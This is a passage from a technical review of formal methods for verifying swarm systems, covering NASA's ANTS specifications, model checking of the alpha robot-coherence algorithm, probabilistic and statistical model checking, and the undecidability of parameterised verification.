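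The first half of this verdict seems generous. The definition names the new memory m′ but includes no rule for how m′ differs from m, so the specification allows goals to change without describing how. The team conceded part of this when it asked for a more robust way to describe what the leader's model is and how it is created and modified. A memory also takes a lot of computation to check. If a leader stores one yes-or-no fact about each of 80 asteroids, its memory alone has 2⁸⁰ possible values (more than 10²⁴).

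Specifications that people check only by eye tend to contain slips. In the 2012 chapter, the function for receiving a message from a worker has the output SentMessageWorker, the same as the function for sending one. The list of possible outputs includes ReceivedMessageWorker, but no function produces it, an error that even a very simple program could have found.

### The leader as a Markov chain

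The project saw the greatest potential for emergence in WSCCS, the Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems. This is also a process algebra, but each action carries a weight, and all agents act in step, one action each per tick of a clock. One of the actions open to a communicating leader is:

50ω² : SendMessageWorker . Communicating

The 50 is the action's relative frequency and the exponent 2 is its priority. The last word names the state the leader is in afterwards. A communicating leader has 14 such actions to choose from:

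| Actions | How many | Frequency of each | Priority | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send to, or receive from, a worker or another leader | 4 | 50 | 2 | Communicating |
| Send or receive a message in error | 2 | 1 | 1 | Communicating |
| Reason deliberately or reactively | 2 | 50 | 2 | Reasoning |
| Sort and store data, generate a model, predict, remedy a fault | 4 | 17 | 2 | Processing |
| Diagnose a fault, recover from one | 2 | 16 | 2 | Processing |

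Priorities come first. By the rule that Rouff and colleagues print,

nω^(k+l) + mω^k = nω^(k+l)

When a higher-priority action is available, a lower-priority one is never chosen, whatever its frequency, so the two errors never happen. The probability of each of the remaining twelve actions depends on its frequency. The frequencies add up to 4 × 50 + 2 × 50 + 4 × 17 + 2 × 16 = 400, so the leader sends a message to a worker with probability 50/400, or 12.5 per cent, and processes data for recovery with probability 16/400, or 4 per cent.

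Adding up the actions that lead to the same state gives the chance of each move. The four message actions total 200 out of 400, so a communicating leader goes on communicating with probability 0.5. The team did the same for the other states and obtained a Markov chain:

| From | To communicating | To reasoning | To processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
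| Processing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The published matrix has a fourth row for a leader's starting state, to which the leader never returns.) The designers chose the zero because they wanted a leader to reason about its results before reporting them.

To see where a leader will be after two steps, multiply the matrix by itself. A leader that is communicating now can be communicating two steps later in two ways: it communicates in between (0.5 × 0.5) or it reasons in between (0.25 × 0.5). It can't get there by way of processing. The total is 0.375. The other entries follow in the same way:

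| From | Communicating after two steps | Reasoning | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Reasoning | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Processing | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

As the number of steps grows, every entry approaches one third. The limit is one third because each column of the first matrix, like each row, adds up to 1, so a leader that is equally likely to be in any of the three states now will be equally likely to be in any of them at the next step. The distance from one third shrinks by a factor of four at each step, and after eight steps no entry is off by more than about 0.00002. In the long run, a leader spends a third of its time in each working state, whichever state it started in.

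Rouff and colleagues call this only an example of the predictions that Markov chains may deliver. The numbers depend entirely on the options and weights the modellers choose. *Verification of Emergent Behaviors in Swarm-based Systems*, an earlier paper by Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues, gives a communicating leader a 50 per cent probability of moving to processing, twice the later figure. In that version, the leader can only reason or process next and cannot continue communicating.

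### A leader that never stops reasoning

The matrix doesn't follow from the definitions the team printed. In the definitions of the reasoning leader and the processing leader, the two reasoning actions have priority 3, and every other action has priority 2 or 1. The authors apply the priority rule when they conclude that a leader never sends a message in error. By the same rule, a reasoning leader can do nothing except reason. The definitions actually give this matrix:

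| From | To communicating | To reasoning | To processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Processing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A leader that starts out communicating would begin reasoning after 2.5 steps on average and never stop. It would be useless because it would never send its workers another order.

The definitions probably contain a slip. The paper's table of actions gives reasoning priority 2, and with that value the published matrix is correct. A processing leader would still have to reason before communicating, because no action leads directly from processing to communicating. The mismatch also appears in the earlier conference version by Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues, *Properties of a Formal Method for Prediction of Emergent Behaviors*, so it is not a printer's error in the journal.

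The 2012 chapter changes the priorities again. It gives priority 4 to three of the processing actions open to a communicating leader and priority 3 or 2 to everything else, so under strict priority the leader would always process next. Yet the chapter also puts the leader's chance of deliberate reasoning at 25 per cent, and a little later in the text at 50 per cent.

A model checker would have found the original mistake almost instantly, because the model has only three working states to search. The printed definitions violate the formula AG EF communicating, which requires that the system can get back to communicating from every reachable state.

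The model's treatment of errors is a separate weakness that correcting the priorities wouldn't remove. Priorities make sense for choices, but a craft doesn't choose whether to garble a message. Because errors have a lower priority than everything else, they never occur in the model. With priority 2, each kind of error would have had a probability of 1/402, about 0.25 per cent, which may be what the frequency of 1 was meant to express.

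### From one leader to many

To move from one leader to a swarm, the team multiplied weights. If two communicating leaders both send a message to a worker in the same tick, the joint weight is 50ω² × 50ω² = 2,500ω⁴. The total for all pairs of permitted actions is 160,000ω⁴, so the probability is about 1.56 per cent, which is 12.5 per cent squared. For *n* leaders the joint weight is

50^(c+r) × 16^a × 17^b × ω^(2n)

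where *c* leaders communicate, *r* reason, *a* do the processing with frequency 16 and *b* do the processing with frequency 17. Because 50 is so much larger than 16 or 17, Rouff and colleagues conclude that the swarm will communicate and reason "much more often" than it processes.

This comparison of single actions leaves out how many there are of each kind. A communicating leader has two ways to reason and six ways to process, and the weights in each group add up to 100. For ten such leaders, the weight of all ten reasoning is 100¹⁰, the same as the weight of all ten processing, so the two are equally likely. This agrees with the one-third result for a single leader.

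The leaders in this calculation have no effect on one another. Suppose a swarm has two leaders, A and B, both communicating. In a given tick, A receives a message from another leader with probability 12.5 per cent, whatever B does, and B sends a message to a leader with the same probability, whatever A does. So in seven out of eight cases in which A receives a message, B hasn't sent one. Process algebras normally have a way to make sending and receiving happen together, but the ANTS definitions don't use it. The *n*-leader result, which the paper calls emergent behaviour, is therefore the one-leader result repeated *n* times, and no part of it comes from interaction.

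Interaction between leaders could make a swarm's behavior depend on its size. Suppose every leader that receives a message forwards it to each other leader with probability 0.1, even if it has received the message before. In a swarm of ten leaders, each message leads on average to 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 further messages, and the traffic dies out. In a swarm of twelve, the average is 1.1, and the traffic can grow until it fills the radio link. Each leader follows the same rule in both swarms, so studying one leader alone would not reveal the difference. The use of WSCCS on insect colonies gives some reason to think it could express a rule like this, but the ANTS trial did not test that.

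Calculating the swarm's emergent behaviour in WSCCS would also have been laborious. Two leaders with 14 actions each have 196 possible joint actions per tick, and ten leaders have about 289 billion. The team reported that there were no effective tools for calculating or interpreting the emergent behaviour of more than two agents in WSCCS, and no tools for visualising it.

### Can only simulation study emergence?

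Rouff and colleagues attribute the simulation-only view, which they reject, to a 2003 paper by Brueckner and Parunak. FAST excluded simulation from its trial partly because simulated runs can miss a harmful behaviour, and partly because simulation studies describe emergent behaviour only after it has appeared.

The team replied that simulation and testing had proved insufficient for missions much simpler than ANTS, and that formal analysis would complement them. They added that one mistake can destroy a mission worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a very expensive analysis tool could pay for itself by saving a single mission. More modestly, they suggested that engineers might derive a list of possible emergent behaviours from formal specifications, much as they already derive test cases, and then investigate each one.

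The cost argument depends on how much a tool would raise the chance of a successful mission, which nobody knows. If the tool costs 20 million dollars and a lost mission costs 500 million, the tool is worth buying only if it raises that chance by at least 4 percentage points. Whether it would do so depends on whether formal analysis of emergence works, which the objectors deny.

FAST's own results don't settle this dispute in its favour. The one-third result is exact, but simulating a single leader for 10,000 steps would have found the same thirds to within about a percentage point. Simulating the printed definitions would also have revealed the leader stuck in reasoning after a handful of steps. The objectors are right that simulation takes little effort and catches gross errors early. Their claim that formal analysis is infeasible in general is less convincing, because researchers have since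 proved properties of swarms, including some for any number of agents, as later sections describe.

### The method that was to combine all four

No single notation was enough, so the team proposed to combine them. Rouff and colleagues listed what the combined method would need and where each ability might come from. The main items were:

| Ability | Starting point | What the team thought was missing |
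|---|---|---|
| Describe protocols between craft | CSP | Nothing |
| Handle delayed and queued messages | Variants of CSP | Plain CSP lacks it |
| Give actions priorities and frequencies | WSCCS | Nothing |
| Track a leader's model of its surroundings | X-machines | A fuller account of what the model contains and how it changes |
| Reason with uncertain or conflicting information | Unity Logic | Most of it; other logics may be necessary |
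| Predict emergent behaviour | WSCCS | Greater use of probability, Markov chains or chaos theory |
| Decide whether goals have been met | None | All of it |
| Form new goals | None | All of it |

The last two rows matter a lot for ANTS because its leaders are supposed to judge when they have learned enough about one asteroid and then choose the next. The team hoped a modified X-machine might help, since it can at least store the goals. But storing the goal "map this asteroid" is easy compared with defining when the map is good enough, which a notation can't do.

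The list is also optimistic in places. In it, the team describes the ability to represent a craft in several states at once as well established in WSCCS, but elsewhere in the same paper they name the limit of one state per craft as a drawback of the notation. This limit matters because a real leader would presumably need to receive messages while it is reasoning.

In 2004, Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues wrote in *Formal Methods for Autonomic and Swarm-based Systems* that work to merge the methods was under way. Eight years later, Hinchey and colleagues presented a looser arrangement called viewpoint integration, in which the leader has a separate specification in each notation. CSP describes the messages, WSCCS the probabilities, X-machines the memory and Unity Logic the conditions for each move. Hinchey and colleagues print in bold anything that one view mentions and another defines, and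 suggest colour coding for longer specifications.

Bold type helps a human reader, but it can't guarantee that the views agree, and two of the team's own fragments may contradict each other. Under the WSCCS definition in *Properties of a Formal Method for Prediction of Emergent Behaviors*, a leader that is processing can't send a message until it has reasoned. The Unity Logic fragment in the same paper has a line in which a leader moves from processing to communicating by sending a message to a worker. If the Unity lines list the moves a leader may make, the two views contradict each other. They are consistent only if the line means that a leader would be communicating if it ever sent such a message while processing.

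Merging the underlying definitions of the four notations would have exposed a contradiction like this. Hinchey and colleagues planned this tighter integration but say they lacked the budget and time to complete it. They still conclude in the chapter that the combination can specify and "even predict" the emergent behaviour of a swarm like ANTS. The published fragments support the claim about specification for parts of a leader spacecraft, but they don't support the claim about prediction, because the only prediction for many craft treats them as independent of one another.

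### From notations to generated code

Some of the team went on to other approaches. *Using Formal Methods and Agent-Oriented Software Engineering for Modeling NASA Swarm-Based Systems* (Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues, 2007) combined formal methods with agent-oriented software engineering, which designs a program as a set of agents with roles and interactions. That paper and the later *Modeling NASA swarm-based systems* (2011) describe their contributions as advances in modelling, implementing and testing swarm missions. This aim was more practical than FAST's, since engineers have to build the software whether or not anyone can predict the swarm's emergent behaviour.

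Hinchey also worked with Emil Vassev on the Autonomic System Specification Language (ASSL), a notation for systems that manage themselves. A specification has three levels: the swarm as a whole, the messages, and the individual craft. ASSL comes with a program that turns the specification into working Java code. In *Developing Experimental Models for NASA Missions with ASSL* (2010), Vassev and Hinchey report specifying self-configuring, self-healing and self-scheduling policies for ANTS, proposing a model of its safety requirements, and running the generated prototypes in simulation.

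At the centre of an ASSL policy is the fluent, a situation that one event begins and another ends. This one comes from a self-healing policy:

FLUENT inLosingSpacecraft { INITIATED_BY { EVENTS.spaceCraftLost } TERMINATED_BY { EVENTS.earthNotified } }

The policy then maps this situation to an action, notifyEarth, so when the swarm loses a craft, it notifies Earth and does nothing else. This example is meant to show the syntax, and it falls far short of the self-healing that ANTS needs, in which a worker takes over from a lost ruler without waiting for Earth. It also doesn't specify what should happen if a second craft is lost before the message about the first has gone out, which is quite possible in a mission expected to lose more than 600.

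The ASSL toolset checks a specification for consistency before generating code. It looks for mismatched types and ambiguous definitions, and it applies built-in rules, one of which requires every specification to contain at least one self-management policy. Vassev and Hinchey say that the checker can't detect logical errors and so can't establish safety or liveness properties, such as freedom from deadlock.

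An ANTS policy in the same paper shows what this leaves for human readers to check. The policy protects a craft against insecure messages by checking the sender's certificate. As printed, the event "private message insecure" has the guard NOT thereIsInsecureMsg, while the event "private message secure" has the same guard without the NOT. The guards appear reversed, though they may be correct if ASSL counts a measurement as true when its value is acceptable. If they are reversed, the craft would trust messages it ought to reject, and the checker would not catch the mistake because both versions are well formed.

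A model checker could find such errors, and Vassev and Hinchey planned one that would build its state graph directly from the specification. Their 2011 progress report, *Developing Model-Checking Mechanisms for ASSL*, described four checking mechanisms, of which only the consistency checker was fully implemented. The search engine for the built-in model checker was still under development. The ANTS policies had passed a consistency check and run as simulated prototypes, but neither paper reports that a model checker had verified any safety or liveness property of ANTS.

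The worked example in the 2011 report concerns the Voyager 2 probe instead. The property is that whenever the probe takes a picture, it eventually sends a message to the antennas on Earth. The report's own analysis produced a simplified graph of seven states, each leading only to the next. The property must hold on this graph because its only run ends with the message. A real test would include runs in which something goes wrong, such as one where a second picture arrives while the probe is still processing the first.

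Those extra runs cause the graph's explosive growth. Vassev and Hinchey considered limiting it through abstraction, or by giving parts of the specification a probability weight and dropping those below a threshold such as 0.5. Dropping parts would shrink the graph, but the answer would then hold only with some probability, and the search could miss rare faults such as the double takeover.

They also planned to run Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, on the generated code. It checks the program itself, including any later changes, and can find deadlocks that a check of the specification missed. They report that it works well on up to about 10,000 lines of code. The Voyager specification for one probe and its antennas was already more than 1,000 lines long before ASSL turned it into Java.

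## Model checking a swarm of fixed size

The ANTS papers report no run of a model checker, but researchers in Liverpool and Bristol did apply one to the control algorithm of a real robot swarm. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, chose the alpha algorithm, which Nembrini had designed to keep a group of mobile robots together by short-range radio alone. Each robot regularly calls out to the others and counts the replies, so it learns how many neighbours it has but not where they are. It then follows three rules:

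- While at least α neighbours answer, drive straight ahead.
- When fewer than α answer, turn round and drive back.
- On regaining contact, turn in a random direction, so that the swarm doesn't collapse in on itself.

The threshold α is a number the designer chooses. A robot also steers around anything in its way.

### From robots to states

A real robot can be anywhere and face any way, which gives it infinitely many states. Dixon and colleagues made the number finite by placing the robots on a square grid, with at most one robot per square, four possible headings and moves of one square at a time. The grid wraps around, so a robot that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot is normally in "forward" mode, but switches to "coherence" mode while it is trying to get back to the swarm. On a 5 × 5 grid, one robot has 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 states.

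The rules then become transitions. A robot in forward mode that has contact moves one square ahead. If it has lost contact, it reverses direction, moves one square and switches to coherence mode. It keeps going in that direction until it regains contact, then turns left or right and returns to forward mode. In the basic version, α is 1 and the radio reaches the eight surrounding squares.

Combining the robots multiplies their numbers of states. Two robots on the 5 × 5 grid have 40,000 joint states, and three have 8 million. On an 8 × 8 grid, three robots have about 134 million.

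The property is G F connected(i) for each robot i, which means that a robot that loses contact always regains it. Dixon and colleagues used the model checker NuSMV to check this property for every starting position in which the robots are in contact.

### Two robots stay together, three don't

Suppose all robots move at the same moment. Robot A is at (0,0), heading south, and robot B is just above it at (0,1), heading north. After one step they are out of range. Both notice and reverse, and after the second step they are next to each other again. Each then turns left or right at random. If they end up heading the same way, they travel side by side from then on; otherwise they separate, reverse and meet again. NuSMV confirmed that two robots always regain contact on every grid tried, from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8.

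With three robots the property fails. This is the counterexample for the 5 × 5 grid:

| Step | A | B | C | C in contact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0), north | (0,1), north | (1,0), south | Yes |
| 1 | (0,1), north | (0,2), north | (1,4), south | No |
| 2 | (0,2), north | (0,3), north | (1,0), north | No |
| 3 | (0,3), north | (0,4), north | (1,1), north | No |
| 7 | (0,2), north | (0,3), north | (1,0), north | No (same state as step 2) |

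C drives off the bottom of the grid, detects no neighbors and turns back, as it should. But A and B still detect each other, so neither turns. All three now travel north at the same speed, with C two squares behind A, and the run repeats every five steps.

Nembrini already knew of this flaw, which can arise whenever a robot or group of robots has only one link to the rest of the swarm. He had corrected it in a later version, the beta algorithm. The model checker therefore found a known fault, but nobody had to specify where to look for it.

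The same failure occurs on every larger grid. Dixon and colleagues proved that this is true of any counterexample in which the robots would also stay out of contact on an infinite grid. A successful check of one configuration doesn't guarantee success in others, so anyone who stopped after the two-robot checks would have had the wrong impression of the algorithm, even though the proof was correct.

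### Who moves when

The model also has to fix the order in which the robots move, and Dixon and colleagues tried four options.

| Order of moves | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| All at the same moment | Property holds | Fails |
| One at a time, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
| One at a time, each once per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
| Any order, as long as no robot waits forever | Fails | Fails |

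Two robots fail when they take turns because one reacts to the separation before the other does. For example, suppose A is at (4,0) and B is at (0,1), both heading north. (Columns 4 and 0 are neighbours across the edge.) B moves to (0,2) and out of range. A reverses and moves to (4,4). Then B reverses and moves to (0,1). Both are now heading south, two rows apart, and neither ever catches up with the other.

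The researchers ended up preferring the first option in the table, although they had expected the last to be the most realistic because real robots have no common clock. The real robots move at nearly the same speed and check for contact several times per move, so two robots that lose contact turn back at almost the same time. The last option allows one robot to take hundreds of steps while another stands still.

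The assumption that all members react at once seems right for those robots, but it may not hold for spacecraft. On the slow radio link proposed for ANTS, one craft could notice that it has lost contact with a neighbour well before the neighbour notices. A modeller would have to compare that delay with how far the craft travel in the meantime before making the same assumption.

### Changing the settings

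Dixon and colleagues tried a longer radio range and a higher threshold, with all robots moving at once, but neither made the property hold for three robots. With a range of two squares, the property still held for two robots and failed for three. With α = 2, which requires each of three robots to hear both of the others, the property failed again. In that counterexample, all three robots end up driving north in coherence mode, each looking for the other two.

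In each of the published counterexamples for these two variants, two robots that face each other on neighbouring squares swap places in a single step, which real robots could do only by driving through one another. The three-robot run in the table above has no such swap. For the longer range, a counterexample without a swap is easy to build by hand on an 8 × 8 grid. A starts at (0,2) and B at (0,3), both heading north, and C starts at (1,0), heading south. C loses contact at once, turns back and then follows four squares behind A forever. For α = 2, the team saw the same kind of failure in a separate simulation.

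With larger swarms, the formula could hold even after the swarm has broken up. If α is 1 and four robots split into two pairs that never meet again, every robot still has a neighbour, so the formula is satisfied. Dixon acknowledges this in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* and lists other details that the checks left out. For instance, the algorithm is meant for robots whose radio reaches further than their obstacle sensors, which reach further than one step. The basic model sets all three distances to one square.

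Simulation studies of the algorithm typically use 40 robots and an α of 5, 10 or 15. Dixon and colleagues defend using two or three robots, arguing that this is a harder test than a large swarm because a robot with few neighbours is easy to lose. Small models are therefore useful for finding faults, but a fault found with three robots doesn't show how often a swarm of 40 would lose a member. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, checked the alpha algorithm for swarms of any size, using a method explained in the next section.

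### Positions relative to one robot

Three robots driving north in formation on a wrap-around grid look much the same wherever they are, or if the whole formation is turned to face east. A model that stores absolute positions treats all these cases as different states. In *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) avoided this duplication by choosing one robot as the reference, fixing it at (0,0) facing north, and recording where the others are relative to it. To represent the reference robot moving one square north, the model moves all the others one square south.

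Measuring positions relative to the lost robot C reduces the five states of the loop in the three-robot counterexample to one. From step 2 onwards, A is always one column to the left of C and two rows ahead, and B is one column to the left and three rows ahead.

On an 8 × 8 grid the reference robot no longer needs its 64 positions and four headings, which could cut the number of states by a factor of 256. The actual factor was 128, because the new model needed an extra yes-or-no variable for random turns. These are the numbers of states that three robots can actually reach:

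| Order of moves | Absolute positions | Relative positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 1.1 million | 0.2 million |
| Each once per round, in any order | 48.4 million | 0.7 million |
| Any order, as long as no robot waits forever | 68.1 million | 0.5 million |

For three robots, the largest grid that NuSMV could check grew from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16. On a 6 × 6 grid, the time for one check fell from almost ten hours to seven minutes.

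The gain in the number of robots was much smaller. On an 8 × 8 grid, each further robot multiplies the number of states by 512, so even the full 256-fold reduction does not offset one more robot. With four robots on a 6 × 6 grid, checking the relative model did not finish within the five-day limit. When Antuña and colleagues restricted the starting positions, this check produced a counterexample, but checking the absolute model still did not.

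This shortcut discards absolute position, which doesn't matter on an empty grid. But an ANTS team surveys an asteroid, so the model must also record where the asteroid lies relative to the reference craft, and that removes most of the saving.

Antuña and colleagues left out the option in which all robots move at once, because it allows robots to swap squares, although Dixon and colleagues had considered that option the most realistic. Antuña and colleagues also wrote their own model of the algorithm, which treats collision avoidance more explicitly. Two robots moving in a fixed order on a 5 × 5 grid always regain contact in this model, but not in the earlier one. A designer who had only one of the models could not have known that the result depended on the model. Antuña and colleagues believe theirs is closer to what the algorithm intends, but they left open whether either model contains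 a mistake.

### Counting robots instead of tracking them

If the robots are identical and their positions don't matter, a model can record only how many robots are doing each thing. Konur, Dixon and Fisher modelled foraging robots this way in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*. Each robot is doing one of five things: searching, grabbing a food item, depositing it at the nest, heading home empty-handed or resting. A model that tracks 100 of these robots individually has 5¹⁰⁰ joint states, or about 10⁷⁰, while one that only counts the robots in each activity has about 4.6 million.

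Counting in this way loses the identity of each robot. A modeller can still require that a team never has two rulers, since that depends only on the number of rulers. The modeller can no longer require that every worker eventually gets a turn to transmit, because the model doesn't record whether the same worker is always left waiting.

The foraging model needed a second simplification because a robot gives up an activity after 50 seconds. If the model advances second by second, a robot has up to 250 combinations of activity and elapsed time, and even the possible counts are too numerous to search. Konur and colleagues therefore used equations for the average numbers, rounded to whole robots. If 20 robots are searching and each finds food with probability 0.3, the model moves exactly six of them to grabbing. In a real swarm, the number would vary and would often be four or eight.

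The main question was whether the swarm gains or loses energy. A robot uses 50 units of energy per time step when searching or grabbing, 4 when heading home and 2 when resting, while each item of food provides 250. The swarm starts with 2 million units. The team used PRISM to calculate the probability that the swarm's energy never falls below its starting level after the first 2,000 seconds. They did this for swarms of 100 to 500 robots, varying the probability of finding food from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The result was 0.59.

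Because the model uses averages, its outcome is fixed once the size of the swarm and the chance of finding food are set. So 0.59 seems to be the share of those settings in which the swarm sustains itself, not the chance that a particular swarm survives. A designer could use it to compare settings, but would need a model that keeps the random variation to estimate how likely a run of bad luck is to exhaust a given swarm.

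In another check, the team made food scarcer over time, cutting the chance of finding it by 0.1 every 1,000 seconds. PRISM confirmed that the swarm's energy never fell below 1.9 million units at any size from 100 to 500 robots. A longer version of the study followed in 2012 as *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking*. Dixon notes that these models ignore the time robots spend avoiding one another, which would matter more as the arena fills up.

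Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, used the same counting idea for five robots that fetch items in a cloakroom. They set the probabilities in their PRISM model from 1,000 runs of a simple simulator and ten runs of a detailed one. This bases the model on measurements, but they averaged over the runs first, which can hide rare failures. One of their requirements is that robots never block the fire exit. If three robots blocked it in one run out of 1,000, the average number of robots at the exit would rise by only 0.003.

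### Micro air vehicles that search for a user

A model can also count the robots at each place, which keeps their rough positions and loses only which robot is which. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* (Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt) does this for small fixed-wing aircraft that look for a person in a disaster area and set up a radio link to them. The aircraft have no satellite positioning. They spread out over a branching grid with 100 metres between points, and an aircraft that reaches an empty point circles there as a relay. Later aircraft that pass the relay raise its level of "pheromone", a number that stands in for the scent trails of ants. The level also falls over time, and a relay whose level runs out flies home.

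At each relay, an aircraft on its way out chooses between left and right. At the launch point the probability of going left is

(0.75 + L)² / ((0.75 + L)² + (0.75 + R)²)

where L and R are the pheromone levels on the two sides. If a relay has just settled on the left, with a level of 0.7, and nobody has explored the right, the probability is 1.45² / (1.45² + 0.75²), or about 0.79. Most aircraft follow the trail, but about one in five tries the new branch. Further out, a correction factor gives all points at the same distance an equal chance of a visit when the pheromone levels are equal.

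To make the model small enough for PRISM, the team used time steps of ten seconds, rounded pheromone levels to a coarse scale of whole numbers, and launched exactly one aircraft per step. In the original simulations, a person launched one every 7.5 to 22.5 seconds. The team compared models with and without the fixed launch interval and found only very minor differences.

They also assumed that the aircraft never collide, because only 2.6 per cent of the 7,500 aircraft in 500 earlier simulations had collided. But those simulations averaged 15 aircraft each, so if every collision involved two aircraft, there was about one collision for every five simulations.

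Even with these simplifications, PRISM could search all states only for swarms of five, six or seven aircraft. With eight, the model was too large for a computer with 196 gigabytes of memory. For five aircraft, the probability of reaching the user within 30 minutes ranged from 0.04 to 0.98, depending on where the user was. For swarms of up to 20, the team used sampling instead.

### Sampling runs

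Statistical model checking simulates many random runs of the model and checks whether the property holds on each one. The fraction of runs on which it holds is the estimate of its probability. If the swarm reaches the user in 8,200 of 10,000 runs, the estimate is 0.82. This method needs little memory because it never builds the full set of states.

The number of runs depends on how accurate the answer must be. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that after *n* independent runs the chance of an estimate being wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to take

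n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Dividing ln(2/δ), about 3.689, by 2ε², or 0.0002, gives 18,445 runs. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent roughly doubles this, to about 38,000. Reducing the error to 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence increases it far more, to 1.84 million.

The formula doesn't include the size of the swarm, so a swarm of 1,000 craft needs the same number of runs as a swarm of ten, although each run takes longer to simulate. This makes sampling the most practical way to get probabilities for a swarm as large as ANTS.

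Gainer and colleagues used 500 runs in their first experiment and report an average margin of 2 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would require 6,623 runs for the same margin and confidence. They could use fewer because a margin calculated from the observed results is narrower when most probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For a probability of one half, 500 runs give a margin of nearly 6 points.

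Margins of error calculated from the results can also mislead. If a swarm fails on average once in 1,000 missions, there is a 61 per cent chance that 500 simulated runs contain no failure. The simplest textbook formula then gives an estimated failure probability of zero, with a margin of zero. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, found that many tools use unsound statistical methods, which give wrong results more often than the stated confidence allows.

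Sampling can't give certainty, and it is least reliable for rare faults. *AS2FM* (2025), which applies the method to robot software, reports that it scales better than a full search and finds unusual cases faster than ordinary testing, but can miss rare ones. In the takeover example from the first section, two workers both became ruler about once in 180 takeovers. An estimate with an error of 0.01 can't distinguish that rate from zero. It takes 538 simulated takeovers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. *Probabilistic Verification for Modular Network-on-Chip Systems (extended version)* (2025), which studies communication inside computer chips, reports that models with rare events need hundreds of thousands of runs.

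Sampling also requires a probability for every choice in the model, whereas NuSMV could try all the orders in which the robots might move. Each run must also end, so a property like "always regains contact" needs a deadline before it can be checked this way.

### How large the checks are now

Published examples of exhaustive model checking from 2025 are still small. The case study in *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) has three drones and a ground controller. In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025), Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues checked five robots that cross one another's paths on a 50 × 50 grid. This seems to be among the largest recent cases that track each robot separately, though the robots share a central map server and so aren't strictly a swarm.

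The search covered all reachable states, between 15,747 and 20,554 of them, and one check took half a second. Three alpha robots on a 5 × 5 grid have far more joint states, 8 million, even though that grid has only a hundredth as many squares. The number is smaller here because each check covers one scenario, with particular speeds, waiting times and destinations. Checking every starting position would be infeasible, since five robots can stand on 2,500 squares in about 10¹⁷ ways. Dixon and colleagues covered every permitted start, but for fewer robots than Trinh and colleagues, who covered every timing of a few chosen journeys.

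Each robot scans for obstacles every 100 milliseconds. The modellers required it to spend more than two scan intervals crossing a 25.5-centimetre square, which limits its speed to 1.275 metres per second. Three scenarios with varied speeds and waiting times passed the check. The model checker found collisions in three others after exploring at most 6,816 states.

One of the failures, a collision, is especially relevant to swarms. All five robots drove at 0.5 metres per second, well below the limit, and all waited 1.5 seconds when blocked. Trinh and colleagues attribute the collision to this uniformity, because identical robots tend to reach a crossing, wait and set off again at the same time. Three of five simulation runs of the scenario finished without a collision.

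## Proofs that hold for any number of agents

Verifying that five robots behave correctly doesn't show that six will. This is a serious limitation for ANTS, whose designers expected to lose most of the craft without knowing which ones or when. Adding members can also cause failures. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* gives the example of a simple rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation but fails once an eleventh joins.

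Checking one size after another never closes the gap, because there is always a larger swarm left to check. Parameterised verification aims to prove a property for every size at once. All agents follow the same template, which fixes an agent's possible states and its rules for moving between them, and S(n) stands for the swarm made of n copies. The parameterised model checking problem is to decide whether

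S(n) ⊨ φ for every n ≥ m

The claim to prove is that property φ holds in every swarm of m or more agents, where m is the number of agents φ mentions. For "craft i and craft j never collide", m is 2. When the agents are identical, any pair of craft is interchangeable with any other, so one formula about craft 1 and craft 2 replaces the 499,500 formulas that a swarm of 1,000 would otherwise need.

### Why no program can always decide

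Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can solve this problem for every template. Apt recalls their three-page paper in *Two three pages papers* (2012). *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012) outlines a proof of this kind that uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can only add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether a counter is at zero. Given large enough counters, it can carry out any computation.

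A swarm can imitate such a machine. One agent runs the program, and each of the others stores at most one unit of one counter. If the first counter is at 5, for example, five agents are in the state "one unit of counter 1". A swarm of ten can therefore store at most nine units across all counters. *Counting Abstraction for the Verification of Structured Parameterized Networks* (2025), which uses a similar proof, notes that the imitation gets stuck when the system is too small.

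Some swarm is large enough to follow the program to its end exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether no swarm of any size reaches the end could therefore decide whether any given program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Other arrangements of agents lead to the same result. In *Undecidability of the Emptiness Problem for Weak Models of Distributed Computing* (2025), the agents stand in a line and together act as a computer's memory tape.

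Despite this result, methods that work on many swarms are still possible. Some occasionally give no answer, and others restrict how the agents can communicate. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) mentions earlier work in which a program could check some non-trivial temporal properties in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows fairly slowly with the size of the input.

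### Recording only which states are occupied

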